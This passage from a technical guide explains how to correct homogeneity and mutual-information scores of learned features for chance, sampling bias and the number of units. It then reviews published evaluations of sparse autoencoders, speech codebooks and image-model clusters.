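Subtracting the baseline removes the average effect of chance, but chance may have raised a particular partition's score by more than the average. The random split in the previous section, which raised homogeneity from 0.189 to 0.214, still raises adjusted homogeneity from 0.18 to 0.20. Comparing this difference with the spread of the shuffled scores would show that it is too small to mean much.

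Shuffling individual inputs also assumes that they are independent. Neighboring patches of an image and neighboring frames of a recording usually share both label and unit, so 1,000 frames may contain no more evidence than 100 separate observations. The shuffled baseline is then too low. Shuffling whole blocks of neighboring inputs, or scoring on held-out recordings, gives a fairer comparison.

### Correcting the entropies themselves

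A different approach is to repair each entropy before combining them. The Miller–Madow correction adds back the expected shortfall, (*m* − 1)/(2*N* ln 2) bits, with *m* taken as the number of values that actually occur. (Li and colleagues print the term as (*m* − 1)/*N*, without the 2, which would double it.)

The correction takes little computation but is too weak when units are small. For the 20 random units of four images each, it lowers the average mutual information from 0.21 bits to about 0.06. With one unit per image, there are 80 occupied units and 80 occupied cells, so H(K) and H(C,K) receive the same correction, the corrections cancel, and homogeneity stays at 1.

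Li and colleagues compared two stronger estimators. The jackknife leaves out one input at a time and uses the change in the estimate to judge how far it is from the value it would approach with more data. The best-upper-bound estimator counts how many values occur once, twice and so on, and takes a weighted sum of these counts, with weights chosen to minimise an upper bound on the mean squared error over all possible distributions. In simulations with ten possible values and at most 50 observations, the jackknife did best when the values were fairly evenly distributed, and the best-upper-bound estimator did best when one value dominated. No estimator is unbiased for every distribution, because the average of any estimate is a polynomial in the true probabilities and entropy is not.

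They then recomputed the V-measures from the word sense competition of 2010:

| System | Clusters per word | Plug-in | Miller–Madow | Jackknife | Best upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per occurrence | 89.1 | 0.316 | 0.295 | 0.274 | −0.036 |
| Hermit (official winner) | 10.8 | 0.162 | 0.131 | 0.107 | 0.110 |
| UoY | 11.5 | 0.157 | 0.143 | 0.131 | 0.114 |
| KSU KDD | 17.5 | 0.157 | 0.132 | 0.110 | 0.076 |
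| Duluth-WSI | 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| Random, about ten clusters | 9.7 | 0.086 | 0.047 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

Only the best-upper-bound estimator moves the trivial solution from first place to last. The jackknife leaves it at 0.274, more than twice the score of any real system. Because the estimated V-measure is a difference between separately estimated entropies, it can be negative even though the true value can't. The random clusters also score above zero under every estimator, so a corrected score still has to be compared with the score for shuffled labels. Both scores have to use the same estimator, since a plug-in baseline would be too high.

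### Fitting on one half and scoring on the other

Held-out scoring measures what an observer could predict about new inputs. The evaluator fills the contingency table from one half of the inputs, turns each column into predicted probabilities, and measures the average surprise at the labels in the other half. Some smoothing is necessary, because a label that never occurred in a unit would otherwise have a predicted probability of zero and an infinite surprise. A simple rule is

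$$q(c|k) = \frac{a_{ck} + s\,p(c)}{a_k + s}, \qquad \text{held-out score} = 1 - \frac{L}{H(C)}$$

where the counts come from the first half, *p(c)* is the overall frequency of the label there, *s* sets the strength of the smoothing, and *L* is the average surprise in the second half. A unit that is missing from the first half gets the overall frequencies. With one unit per image, this happens to every image in the second half. The score is then zero, as it should be.

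The two-unit partition with *s* = 2 scores 0.187 if both halves have the same proportions as the whole. The 20 random units score about −0.10 on average, because the observer has only two images per unit to learn from.

On average, the plug-in conditional entropy underestimates the true H(C|K), so plug-in scores are too high. The cross-entropy bound derived earlier implies that the held-out surprise overestimates it on average, so held-out scores are too low. The two estimates therefore bracket the true value on average, and the gap between them shows how uncertain that value remains given the sample. Training on nine-tenths of the inputs and rotating which tenth is held out narrows the gap.

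The score depends on how many labels the observer has. The 2010 competition included a test of this kind, in which the organisers matched clusters to senses on part of the data and counted correct answers on the rest. Li and colleagues point out that when the part used for matching grew from 60% to 80% of the data, the top ten systems all scored higher and their order changed. They see no obvious way to choose the right size for that part. KSU KDD, the system with 17.5 clusters per word, rose from 50.4% to 52.2%, while UoY rose only from 62.0% to 62.4%. This fits the earlier point that finer units need more labels. Hermit, the winner by V-measure, scored 58.3% with the larger part, slightly below the 58.7% scored by a baseline that puts all occurrences of a word in one cluster.

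As with predictors, all inputs from one source, such as the patches of one photograph, belong on the same side of the split.

### The gain that these corrections leave in place

Suppose one partition sorts a million photographs of cats and dogs into two pure units, and another sorts them into 1,000 pure units of equal size. Both have a homogeneity of 1. The shuffled baseline for the 1,000 units is 0.0007, so adjusted homogeneity is 1 for both. Correcting the entropies changes almost nothing, and the held-out scores are also nearly 1, since an observer has hundreds of labeled examples for each unit.

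This is the correct result, because the 1,000 units do determine the species. Shuffling, bias correction and held-out data remove gains that would vanish in a larger sample. They don't penalize a partition for needing 500 times as many units to reach the same score, so an evaluator who cares about this has to add a separate penalty.

Completeness applies such a penalty. It is 1 for the two units and 1/9.97, or 0.10, for the 1,000. Adjusted mutual information has H(K) in its divisor, so it combines both kinds of correction and gives the 1,000 units about 0.18. A low value can therefore mean that the units are uninformative or only that there are many of them. Reporting adjusted homogeneity alongside completeness distinguishes these cases.

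Another solution is to fix the number of units. *DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for discovering the phonemes of unfamiliar languages, requires exactly 256 units from every system in one of its two tracks, because a system could otherwise improve its mapping from units to phonemes simply by adding units. In the second track, the number of units equals the number of phonemes plus one for silence. With 256 units, the eight baseline systems have an average PNMI (homogeneity with phones as labels) between 0.49 and 0.65 on the test languages. Each two-hour test set contains about 360,000 frames of 20 milliseconds, so the part of the score due to chance should be below 0.01, which is too small to explain the differences.

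Poli and colleagues call the number 256 arbitrary, and any other number would be too. A ranking of systems at 256 units may not hold at 2,000, so comparing them at several numbers of units is useful.

### Matching by the effective number of units

Two partitions with the same number of units can still differ in how finely they divide the data. If one of 1,000 units takes half of the inputs and the rest share the other half equally, the entropy H(K) is 5.98 bits, the same as for a partition into 63 equal units. The effective number of units, 2 to the power H(K), is therefore 63, although the nominal number is 1,000.

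H(K) is the right quantity to match because it is an upper bound on I(C;K), the information the units carry about any set of labels C. Matching it also makes the choice of normaliser unimportant. If two feature sets have the same H(K) and are scored against the same labels, homogeneity, completeness and V-measure depend only on I(C;K), so all three rank the two sets in the same order.

With k-means, an evaluator can change the number of clusters until the effective numbers match. An SAE has a fixed width, but the evaluator can merge its least-used units into a single "other" unit, one at a time, until H(K) is low enough. The evaluator should choose which units to merge by how often they occur and not by the labels, or the merging will fit the labels.

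Matching H(K) doesn't equalise the accidental part, which depends mainly on how many units occur at all. In the example above, both partitions have an effective number of 63, but the baseline given by the formula is 16 times higher for the one with 1,000 units. The shuffled baseline is therefore still needed after matching.

### Charging for the table

A complexity penalty accounts for the number of units within a single score. *An Information-Theoretic External Cluster-Validity Measure* (Dom, 2013) first interprets conditional entropy as the length of a message. The ideal code for that message depends on the contingency table, which a recipient who knows only the unit numbers doesn't have. Sending the table makes the message longer, and conditional entropy doesn't include this added length.

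The recipient knows the unit sizes, so only the division of each column among the labels is missing. A unit of $a_k$ inputs can divide among |C| labels in a fixed number of ways, and Dom charges the logarithm of that number:

$$Q_0 = H(C|K) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \log_2\binom{a_k+|C|-1}{|C|-1}$$

With two labels, each unit's entry in the table takes log₂($a_k$ + 1) bits. The two-unit partition needs 0.81 bits per image for the labels and (2 log₂ 41)/80 = 0.13 for the table, or 0.95 in total. With one unit per image, the labels need no bits but the table needs one bit per image, so this saves nothing over sending the labels directly. The 20 random units need 1.37 bits per image, more than ignoring the units would.

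Rosenberg and Hirschberg object that Q₀ doesn't show how many extra units a given loss of homogeneity would justify. The formula does weigh one bit of table equally with one bit of labels, but their complaint is fair if the evaluator's reasons for wanting fewer units have nothing to do with message length. The penalty also shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, since for a large sample it is about |K|(|C| − 1) log₂ *N*/*N*. For the million photographs in 1,000 pure units, the exact penalty is 1,000 × log₂ 1,001/1,000,000, or 0.01 bits. Q₀ thus penalises units heavily when the sample can't support them, but lightly when they bring a real gain in a large dataset. An evaluator who dislikes fine partitions in principle needs completeness or a fixed number of units.

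Dom also defines Q₂, a version that runs up to 1, but its formula has changed. The older form, which Rosenberg and Hirschberg quote, divides the lowest possible Q₀ by the actual Q₀ and gives the two-unit partition 0.14. Dom replaced it because a user found the changes in its value counterintuitive. The newer form gives the same partition 0.57, but it also gives 0.49 to a single unit containing all 80 images, which reveals nothing about the concepts. Q₀ in bits is easier to interpret than either form of Q₂.

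### Reduced mutual information

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, develop the same idea further. They compare two complete messages that transmit the labels, one for a recipient who doesn't know the units and one for a recipient who does. The first message has to include the total for each label, and the second has to include the table. The saving in bits is the reduced mutual information:

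$$N\,I_{\text{red}} = \log_2\frac{N!\,\prod_{c,k}a_{ck}!}{\prod_c a_c!\,\prod_k a_k!} + \text{cost of the label totals} - \text{cost of the table}$$

The first term is the ordinary mutual information, counted exactly. For the other terms, they replace Dom's assumption that every division of a column is equally likely with a family of distributions that has a parameter α. Values of α near zero make pure columns likely, a value of 1 gives Dom's assumption, and large values favour even mixtures. They choose the α that makes the message shortest. A pure unit of 40 images then takes about 1 bit to send if the other units are pure too, because the recipient needs to know only which label it contains. Under Dom's assumption it takes log₂ 41, or 5.4 bits.

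The main test case is one group per object. Sending the labels of the 80 images without any units takes 80 bits. With one unit per image, the table has 80 columns of one image each, and each column takes 1 bit. The total is again 80 bits, so the saving is zero.

Jerdee and colleagues object to adjusted mutual information because most shuffled tables are nearly uniform, while useful partitions produce very uneven ones. The shuffled average is therefore a poor estimate of the information needed to encode an informative table. This matters for an exact account of information, but an evaluator who only wants to know how high unrelated units would score can measure that directly by shuffling.

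They also reject symmetric normalisation, because a divisor that includes H(K) changes with the candidate and can reverse the ranking given by the mutual information. They divide by the reduced mutual information of the true labels with themselves, which is the same for all candidates. They show that no other divisor both gives a perfect match a score of 1 and always preserves the ranking. Without the reduction, their asymmetric score is homogeneity.

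The table applies the corrections to the partitions of the 80 images from the previous section:

| Partition | Homogeneity | Adjusted homogeneity | Adjusted mutual information (mean) | Dom's Q₀ (lower is better) | Reduced, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Clean split of unit 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Two equal copies | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
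| Random split | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 20 random units (average) | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 1.37 | about 0 |
| One unit per image | 1 | undefined | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The clean split is best on all the corrected scores. The scores differ slightly for the lucky random split, and none of them can show from one sample that its result is due to luck.

Jerdee and colleagues tested the measures on artificial networks of 200 to 51,200 nodes, each with a known division into communities. They ran six community-detection algorithms on the networks and compared the three best using six measures. InfoMap scored highest on all six measures for large networks with clear communities. When the communities were less clear, the highest score went to one of two settings of another method, modularity maximization. Ordinary normalised mutual information mostly gave the higher score to the setting that found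 far too many groups, while the reduced, asymmetric measure gave it to the setting that found somewhat too few.

Unreduced asymmetric normalisation, which is plain homogeneity, did even worse than unreduced symmetric normalisation. It hardly ever gave the higher score to the setting with fewer groups, because its divisor lacks the H(K) term that partly offsets the bias towards more groups. Adjusted and reduced measures gave fairly similar results.

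Disagreement between measures doesn't prove which one is right, and Jerdee and colleagues argue mainly from theory. The most telling evidence comes from networks whose communities were so faint that no algorithm should find them. Ordinary normalised mutual information still indicated success for the setting with many groups, while most other measures fell below zero. For learned features, this supports correcting homogeneity for chance, but the choice between adjusted and reduced versions seems less important.

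### A worked case: the Mimi codebooks

Mimi turns each 80 milliseconds of speech into eight tokens, one from each of eight codebooks. *Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* measures how well each codebook's tokens determine the phoneme. The PNMI is 0.84 for the first codebook and between about 0.55 and 0.67 for the other seven. The study concludes that phonological information is spread over all eight codebooks.

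The sample, two sentences from the TIMIT speech corpus, is small for such a claim. The first sentence has 2,436 frames (42 from each of 58 speakers) and the second has 1,925 (35 from each of 55). The codebook has 2,048 possible tokens and the sentences contain about 25 phonemes, so a full table of tokens by phonemes would have about 51,000 cells, more than 20 times the number of frames for either sentence. With so few frames per cell, a shuffled baseline is essential.

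For the first codebook, the study provides a baseline from shuffled tokens, which score 0.22 on the first sentence and 0.29 on the second. Adjusted homogeneity is (0.84 − 0.22)/(1 − 0.22) = 0.80 for the first sentence and 0.77 for the second, so chance explains little of the result. The study reports the scores as 3.8 and 2.9 times the baseline, but these ratios are harder to interpret because a perfect score would be only 4.5 and 3.4 times the baseline.

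The study gives no baseline for the other seven codebooks, and the first codebook's baseline can't be used for them, because the accidental part of the score depends on how many different tokens occur and how evenly, which may vary between codebooks. If a codebook assigned the 2,436 frames evenly and at random to 1,000 of its tokens, and the 25 phonemes were equally common, its PNMI would be about 0.67, as high as the best of the seven. Six of the seven also score higher on the second sentence, which has fewer frames, as one would expect if much of the score were accidental. These figures therefore don't establish that the later codebooks carry information about phonemes, though they may well do so.

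Shuffling also does not fix a problem with the first codebook. All the speakers read the same two sentences, so a token that reflects one word, or one sequence of sounds, looks like a token for a phoneme. The study's comparison of the two sentences suggests that this happens. For each of 15 phonemes that occur in both, the study measured how much the distribution of tokens differs between the sentences, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (no token in common). The average was 0.61, against 0.14 when the study mixed the frames of the two sentences at random. For several phonemes, including "s" and "g", the value was at or near the maximum.

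An observer who learned from the first sentence which tokens go with "s" would thus recognise almost none of the tokens for "s" in the second. Fitting the table on one sentence and scoring it on the other would probably give a much lower figure than 0.84, at least for the phonemes the sentences share. The study compares the 0.84 with the 0.71 that earlier work reported for another system, SpeechTokenizer, on the full TIMIT training set. It calls this comparison indicative, which may overstate its value, since both the number of frames and the variety of sentences differ.

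### What to report

A reader can judge a homogeneity score if the evaluator reports the following:

| Item | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Numbers of inputs, labels and non-empty units, with the effective number of units | Whether the sample is large enough for the table, and how fine the partition is |
| H(C), with the number of positive examples for a rare concept | How much uncertainty there was to remove |
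| Homogeneity | How well the units determine the concept in this sample |
| Completeness | How much of the units' own variety the concept explains |
| Average and spread of homogeneity with shuffled labels | How much unrelated units of the same sizes would score |
| Held-out score, with the rule for splitting the data | How much an observer could predict about new inputs |
| All of these scores over a range of numbers of units | Whether a comparison depends on the chosen size |

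The last item works best as a graph, with the effective number of units on the horizontal axis and one line each for the plug-in, shuffled and held-out scores. As the units become finer, the plug-in line tends to keep rising. The held-out line usually rises at first, then flattens and turns down once units have too few labeled examples. The turning point shows how fine a partition the labels can support, and more labels would move it to the right. To compare two feature sets, an evaluator can draw both on the same axes and read their scores at equal effective numbers. If one held-out line lies above the other throughout, the ranking doesn't depend on the number of units. If the lines cross, the evaluator has to say at which effective number the comparison holds.

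## What such scores have shown about learned features

Speech researchers report homogeneity under the name PNMI. Several studies of image and language models report closely related measures. Some of these score how well features determine concepts, as homogeneity does, and others score how well concepts determine features, as completeness does.

### The labels of the strongest activations

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on image patches from CLIP. They used photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. For each latent they kept a fixed number of reference images, the ones with the highest average activation, and computed the label entropy of this set:

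$$\text{label entropy} = -\sum_c q_c \log q_c, \qquad q_c = \frac{\text{summed activation on reference images with label } c}{\text{summed activation on all reference images}}$$

It is zero when all the reference images have the same label. To see how it relates to conditional entropy, take a latent that sorts images into two units, active and inactive:

$$H(C|K) = p(\text{active})\,H(C|\text{active}) + p(\text{inactive})\,H(C|\text{inactive})$$

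Label entropy is a version of H(C|active), one term of this sum. It leaves out how often the latent is active and the labels of the images where it is inactive. A latent that is active on a few beagle images and no others therefore gets a perfect score, even if it is inactive on nearly all the other beagle images in the collection.

Label entropy also ignores weaker activations. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten dog breeds, and its ten strongest images all show beagles. Its label entropy is 0 if those ten are the reference images, but H(C|active) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Someone relying on label entropy would call this a beagle latent, although 90% of the images that activate it show other breeds. Weighting by activation also reduces the influence of weaker activations within the reference set. If five images of one class have an activation of 9 and five of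 another have an activation of 1, the label entropy is 0.47 bits, although the set is evenly split.

The score's maximum depends on the number of reference images. With 16 images and equal activations, it is 4 bits. A latent unrelated to the 1,000 classes would score close to that maximum, because 16 random images nearly always have 16 different labels. The classes have an entropy of 9.97 bits if they are equally common, so comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that this latent removes about 6 bits of uncertainty. The score should instead be compared with the scores of random image sets of the same size.

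Lim and colleagues explored their latents using label entropy and how often and how strongly each latent was active. The latents formed two large groups. Many of those that were rarely and weakly active and had high label entropy made no sense to a human viewer. More latents were interpretable in the group that was often and strongly active. In that group, latents with low entropy tended to represent something specific, such as a single class, while those with higher entropy represented a style shared by images of many classes. Label entropy alone therefore doesn't show whether a high-entropy latent is noise or represents something the class labels don't record.

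Entropy also doesn't measure how similar the mixed classes are, so a latent that mixes beagles with poodles scores the same as one that mixes beagles with trucks. Lim and colleagues therefore add the standard deviation of the reference images' labels as a clue to how broad a latent's concept is. This works only because ImageNet orders its classes by meaning, so similar classes tend to have nearby numbers. Renumbering the classes would change the standard deviation but not the entropy.

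### One latent for each class

Beattie and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover classes that were not used in their training. They trained the SAEs on representations of ImageNet patches from DINOv3, an image model itself trained without labels. They then compared the latents with the classes in ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which annotators labeled the objects and surfaces pixel by pixel.

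Their probe R is the predictor-based homogeneity of the best single latent for each class. They also report purity and coverage. Purity is the share of a latent's 16 strongest patches that have the same label. Coverage is the share of the 151 classes for which some latent reaches an average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) of 0.3.

For comparison, they ran the same tests on three older methods: k-means; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most; and semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SemiNMF), which rebuilds the activations from non-negative amounts of learned directions. The coverage figures below are converted into numbers of classes.

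| Method | Probe R | Classes covered, of 151 | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, 16,384 clusters | 0.001 | 4 | 0.795 |
| PCA | 0.259 | 12 | 0.612 |
| SemiNMF | 0.209 | 12 | 0.696 |
| Standard SAE, 16,384 latents | 0.441 | 40 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE, 16,384 latents | 0.479 | 87 | 0.788 |

K-means has the highest purity but almost no predictive value, mostly because its clusters are so small. An average cluster contains one of every 16,384 patches. Even if such a cluster were completely pure, its homogeneity for a class that covers 1% of all patches would be only 0.005, because nearly all patches of the class lie in other clusters. Purity and label entropy don't account for the patches of a class that a cluster misses.

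The result shows that a single small cluster is a poor detector, but there are about 108 clusters for every class, and all of them together might still determine the classes well. A contingency table of clusters against classes would measure this directly, since k-means puts each patch in exactly one cluster. K-means would probably also have had a much higher probe R with a few hundred clusters instead of 16,384.

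The comparison with PCA has a different weakness. For each class, the evaluators chose the best of 16,384 SAE latents but the best of only 256 components for the PCA in the table. A larger pool helps someone searching for a feature, but part of the SAE's lead may come from the size of the pool rather than the quality of the typical latent.

The measures also rank the SAEs differently. A Matryoshka SAE learns to reconstruct the activations from several nested portions of its code, which encourages the first latents to represent general concepts. Compared with the standard SAE, a Matryoshka SAE without TopK had a lower probe R (0.402 against 0.441) but covered 61 classes instead of 40. It was far sparser, with 6.5 active latents per patch instead of 379, so the nested training may not be the only cause of these differences. Adding TopK gave the best probe R and the best coverage, but still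 left 64 classes without a latent that reached the threshold.

The underlying model affects these scores at least as much as the type of SAE does. When Beattie and colleagues applied the best training method to another image model, Perception Encoder, probe R fell from 0.479 to 0.123 and the number of covered classes fell from 87 to 14. The choice of layer also had a large effect. In the smallest DINOv3 model, probe R rose from 0.165 at layer 7 to 0.434 at layer 12, the last layer. Differences between scores from different models or layers therefore can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

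In a second test, the SAEs learned from 56,300 photographs of fish, and the labels were ten body parts. Seven of the ten had a latent above the threshold, and parts that covered more patches had higher average precision. Beattie and colleagues conclude that rare structures are harder to rediscover. That may be true, but part of the pattern comes from the measure itself. Even a feature unrelated to a body part has an average precision roughly equal to the part's share of the patches, so common parts have a higher baseline. Probe R already accounts for class frequency.

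### Concepts in pieces

Another way to judge the best single latent for a class is to compare it with a linear classifier trained on the full activations. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, do this with "normalized F1". For each ADE20K class, they divide the best F1 of any single SAE latent by the classifier's F1. They average this ratio over the classes for which the classifier's F1 is above 0.6.

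For classes that a linear rule can recognise, the best single feature averaged 57.5% in TopK SAEs of 3,072 features trained on the image model DINOv2. Mencattini and colleagues attribute the low score to fragmentation, in which an SAE divides a region such as a ceiling among several features, each active on only some of the region's patches.

The study attributes fragmentation to the training loss. An ordinary SAE's loss is a sum over patches, and each patch's term depends only on its own activations and code, so shuffling the patches of an image would not change the loss. Using one feature for the whole ceiling therefore has no advantage over using five for scattered parts of it. Yet neighboring patches usually belong to the same object, and the study shows that their activations are similar.

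Spatial-SAE divides the code into two parts. The encoder estimates the first part from a patch's neighbors, and a penalty keeps it similar across neighboring patches. The second part captures what remains, such as edges and small objects. Spatial-SAE has the same number of features as an ordinary SAE and nearly the same number active per patch. With about 16 active features, the two-part design raised normalized F1 from 57.5% to 65.4% for TopK SAEs, and by four to five percentage points for the three other types tested.

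The improvement came at a cost in reconstruction, which the study measures by R², the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The figures for TopK SAEs, in percent, show the trade-off:

| Active features per patch | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, normalized F1 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 48.3 | 48.0 |
| Spatial-SAE, normalized F1 | 67.0 | 65.4 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 58.9 | 57.3 |
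| Ordinary SAE, R² | 61.1 | 70.4 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 87.3 | 91.2 |
| Spatial-SAE, R² | 45.1 | 52.4 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 64.9 | 69.1 |

Within each kind of SAE, reconstruction improves and normalized F1 falls as more features become active. With 16 active features each, Spatial-SAE's normalized F1 is about eight points higher than the ordinary SAE's, but most of that lead disappears at equal reconstruction. The ordinary SAE with 16 active features and Spatial-SAE with 256 both have an R² of about 70% and a normalized F1 of about 57%. At an R² of 61.1%, normalized F1 is 58% for the ordinary SAE and 61% for Spatial-SAE. Mencattini and colleagues argue that reconstruction is the wrong basis for comparison, because mixing concepts in one feature can improve it. Someone who wants readable features can accept that argument, but anyone who also needs the SAE to preserve what the model computes has to weigh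 the loss in reconstruction.

Normalized F1 can't show whether the gain comes from less fragmentation. A feature that covers 40% of the ceiling and nothing else has an F1 of 0.57, and so does a feature that covers the whole ceiling but is right only 40% of the time. Homogeneity and completeness distinguish these two problems. Suppose five features divide the ceiling equally, so that the best single feature has an F1 of only 0.33. If each patch's unit is its strongest feature, the five units are pure and the ceiling doesn't lower homogeneity. But knowing that a patch shows the ceiling still leaves log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of uncertainty about its unit, which lowers completeness.

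The study's F1 also counts false positives only in images that contain the class. If a feature for ceilings is also active on snow in outdoor scenes with no ceiling, its F1 does not drop. This makes the features in both kinds of SAE look more specific than they are.

The study's second measure, region coherence, is closer to completeness. It measures the cosine similarity between the codes of two patches, which is 1 when the codes have the same proportions and 0 when they share no active features. Among pairs of patches equally far apart in the image, those from the same annotated region were more similar than those from different regions, by 0.155 for the ordinary TopK SAE and 0.259 for Spatial-SAE. The larger difference for Spatial-SAE supports the claim that it reduces fragmentation.

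However, some of the gain may come from smoothing alone. The annotated regions are smooth, so almost any method that makes neighboring codes alike should match them better. Two other results suggest that smoothing doesn't explain the whole gain. A language model that wasn't told which SAE each feature came from rated Spatial-SAE's features as more consistent in meaning across different images. On artificial data with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better in 96% of comparisons on average.

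In language models, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, measured how many features an SAE uses for one concept. They worked with GPT-2 and questions about 1,000 invented people. The concepts were six relations, such as birth date, employer and university. For each concept *c*, they average the activation of every feature over the questions about it, turn the averages into shares $B_{c,k}$ that sum to one, and compute

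$$\text{effective number of features} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k B_{c,k}\,\ln B_{c,k}\Big)$$

If one feature has 80% of the activity and two others have 10% each, the effective number is 1.9. The formula has the same form as the effective number of units, 2 to the power H(K), but uses only the questions about one concept. If exactly one feature is active on each question, always at the same strength, the result equals 2 to the power H(K|C=*c*). The measure should therefore be grouped with completeness.

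For an ordinary SAE, the effective number ranged from hundreds to thousands at every layer of GPT-2. Yang and colleagues then continued training it with the concept labels, reserving one feature for each of the six relations. The resulting SAE, AlignSAE, had an effective number of about 1 in the deeper layers.

The contrast is partly due to how the measure is defined. The paper's formula sums over only the six reserved slots, so AlignSAE's value can't exceed 6, regardless of its other 10,000 features. The ordinary SAE has no such slots, and values in the hundreds are possible only if the sum covers far more features.

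A high value for the ordinary SAE also doesn't prove that the concept is split across many latents, because the measure counts all activity on the questions about a concept, including activity unrelated to it. Suppose an SAE has one latent that is active on exactly the questions about universities, and a separate latent for each of the 1,000 people. If the university latent and one person latent are equally active on every question, the effective number is 63. With nine latents for each person instead of one, it is about 5,000, although in both cases a single latent determines whether the question is about a university.

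Even without such unrelated activity, the effective number can't distinguish latents that duplicate each other from latents that split a concept between them. It is 10 when ten latents are all active on every question about universities, and also 10 when ten latents each cover a tenth of those questions. Any one latent is a perfect detector in the first case but misses 90% of the questions in the second.

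Yang and colleagues provide better evidence for AlignSAE itself. They measured how often the most active slot was the one reserved for the question's relation. The fraction was 0.238 at the first layer and 1.000 at layer 6, compared with 0.167 by chance. If the most active slot served as the unit, homogeneity and completeness at layer 6 would therefore both be 1. On questions with unfamiliar wording, the fraction was 0.912. Because the six relations count equally, homogeneity is then at least 0.75 by Fano's inequality. But this SAE learned from the labels, so its scores don't show how well unsupervised features match concepts.

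The paper also reports the mutual information gap, a measure from research on disentangled representations. In its usual form, it is the homogeneity of the most informative single feature minus that of the second most informative. For the ordinary SAE, the gap was 0.000 for all six relations, which Yang and colleagues take to show that no feature captured a relation exclusively. A feature could still have captured a relation non-exclusively, since the gap is zero both when the two best features carry no information about the relation and when both determine it perfectly. Reporting the best feature's homogeneity would distinguish these cases. Dividing by a gap of zero also gives no meaningful ratio, so the upper end of the paper's claimed "9–∞×" improvement is uninformative.

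### From concepts to clusters

Laina and colleagues measured the same direction with clusters in place of latents. Their method, quantized reverse probing, takes the vectors that an image model produces for ImageNet photographs and sorts them into 1,000 clusters with k-means. Each photograph also has a list of concepts, such as objects and textures, marked as present or absent. A linear predictor then receives the list and predicts the cluster. The estimate of mutual information is

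$$I(C;K) = H(K) - H(K|C) \;\ge\; H(K) - L$$

where *L* is the predictor's cross-entropy on photographs not used to train it, which on average is an upper bound on H(K|C). H(K) comes directly from the sizes of the clusters.

Working backwards requires only the entropy of 1,000 clusters instead of the joint entropy of a long list of concepts, and it doesn't count overlapping concepts twice. However, the result can't be divided by H(C) to give homogeneity, only by H(K) to give a lower bound on completeness.

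A small example shows why Laina and colleagues prefer this to the usual practice of training one linear classifier per concept on the image vectors. Imagine points that are red or blue and square or round, which a model has placed in four neat clusters in a plane:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | red squares | blue squares |
| Bottom | blue circles | red circles |

In the paper's example, a straight line separates squares from circles but not red from blue. A linear classifier is right about shape 100% of the time and about color 50% of the time, which is chance. The average accuracy makes the model look mediocre, although every cluster has a simple description.

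The reverse predictor does not have this problem. Suppose red and square each count as +1, and blue and round as −1. A point's score for a cluster is the product of their color values plus the product of their shape values. A red square scores 2 for the cluster of red squares, 0 for the two clusters that match it in one respect, and −2 for the cluster of blue circles. The highest score always identifies the right cluster, so the model has separated out "red square" without having a direction for "red".

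The example is a good argument against using linear classifiers on raw vectors, but not against predicting concepts from features. If the four clusters are the units, a contingency table gives a homogeneity of 1 for both color and shape. Predicting clusters from concepts adds the ability to combine concepts. Color alone removes 1 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about the cluster, so its completeness is 0.5, while color and shape together remove both bits.

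Because the predictor is linear, it also cannot recover some groupings that human concepts determine. If one cluster held red squares and blue circles, and another held red circles and blue squares, color and shape would determine the cluster exactly, but a linear predictor could do no better than chance. Laina and colleagues want this restriction because they aim to measure whether a model groups images in a way that makes sense to people.

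They applied the method to many image models trained without labels. The table shows some of those that use the ResNet-50 network design, with scores on a scale up to 100. "Linear accuracy" is the share of ImageNet photographs that a linear classifier classifies correctly from the model's vectors.

| Model | Linear accuracy | Normalised mutual information | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
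| OBoW | 73.8 | 71.5 | 64.1 |
| MoCo-v3 | 74.6 | 71.5 | 64.5 |
| PCL-v2 | 67.6 | 68.9 | 62.1 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 68.7 | 61.2 |
| Trained with labels | – | 83.2 | 78.8 |

The two rankings broadly agree across all the models, with some exceptions. SwAV and DINO have the highest linear accuracy but rank lower on mutual information. PCL-v2 matches them on mutual information, although its linear accuracy is almost eight points lower. Longer training raised DeepCluster-v2's linear accuracy from 74.3 to 75.2 but lowered its normalised mutual information from 70.9 to 69.4. For MoCo-v2, it raised both scores.

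Laina and colleagues note that models trained with clustering, such as OBoW, PCL and DeepCluster-v2, tend to score better than others with similar linear accuracy. They take this to mean that these models are more interpretable. However, the evaluation also begins by clustering the features with k-means, which finds clusters more easily in data that already form compact groups. A different way of forming units might reduce the advantage.

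The study also shows that missing labels can lower a score considerably. Two clusters from MoCo-v2 matched the ImageNet class "French horn", so the predictor often confused them when it had only class labels. It could distinguish them much better when the list of concepts included people. The model had made a distinction that humans can name but the original labels did not cover.

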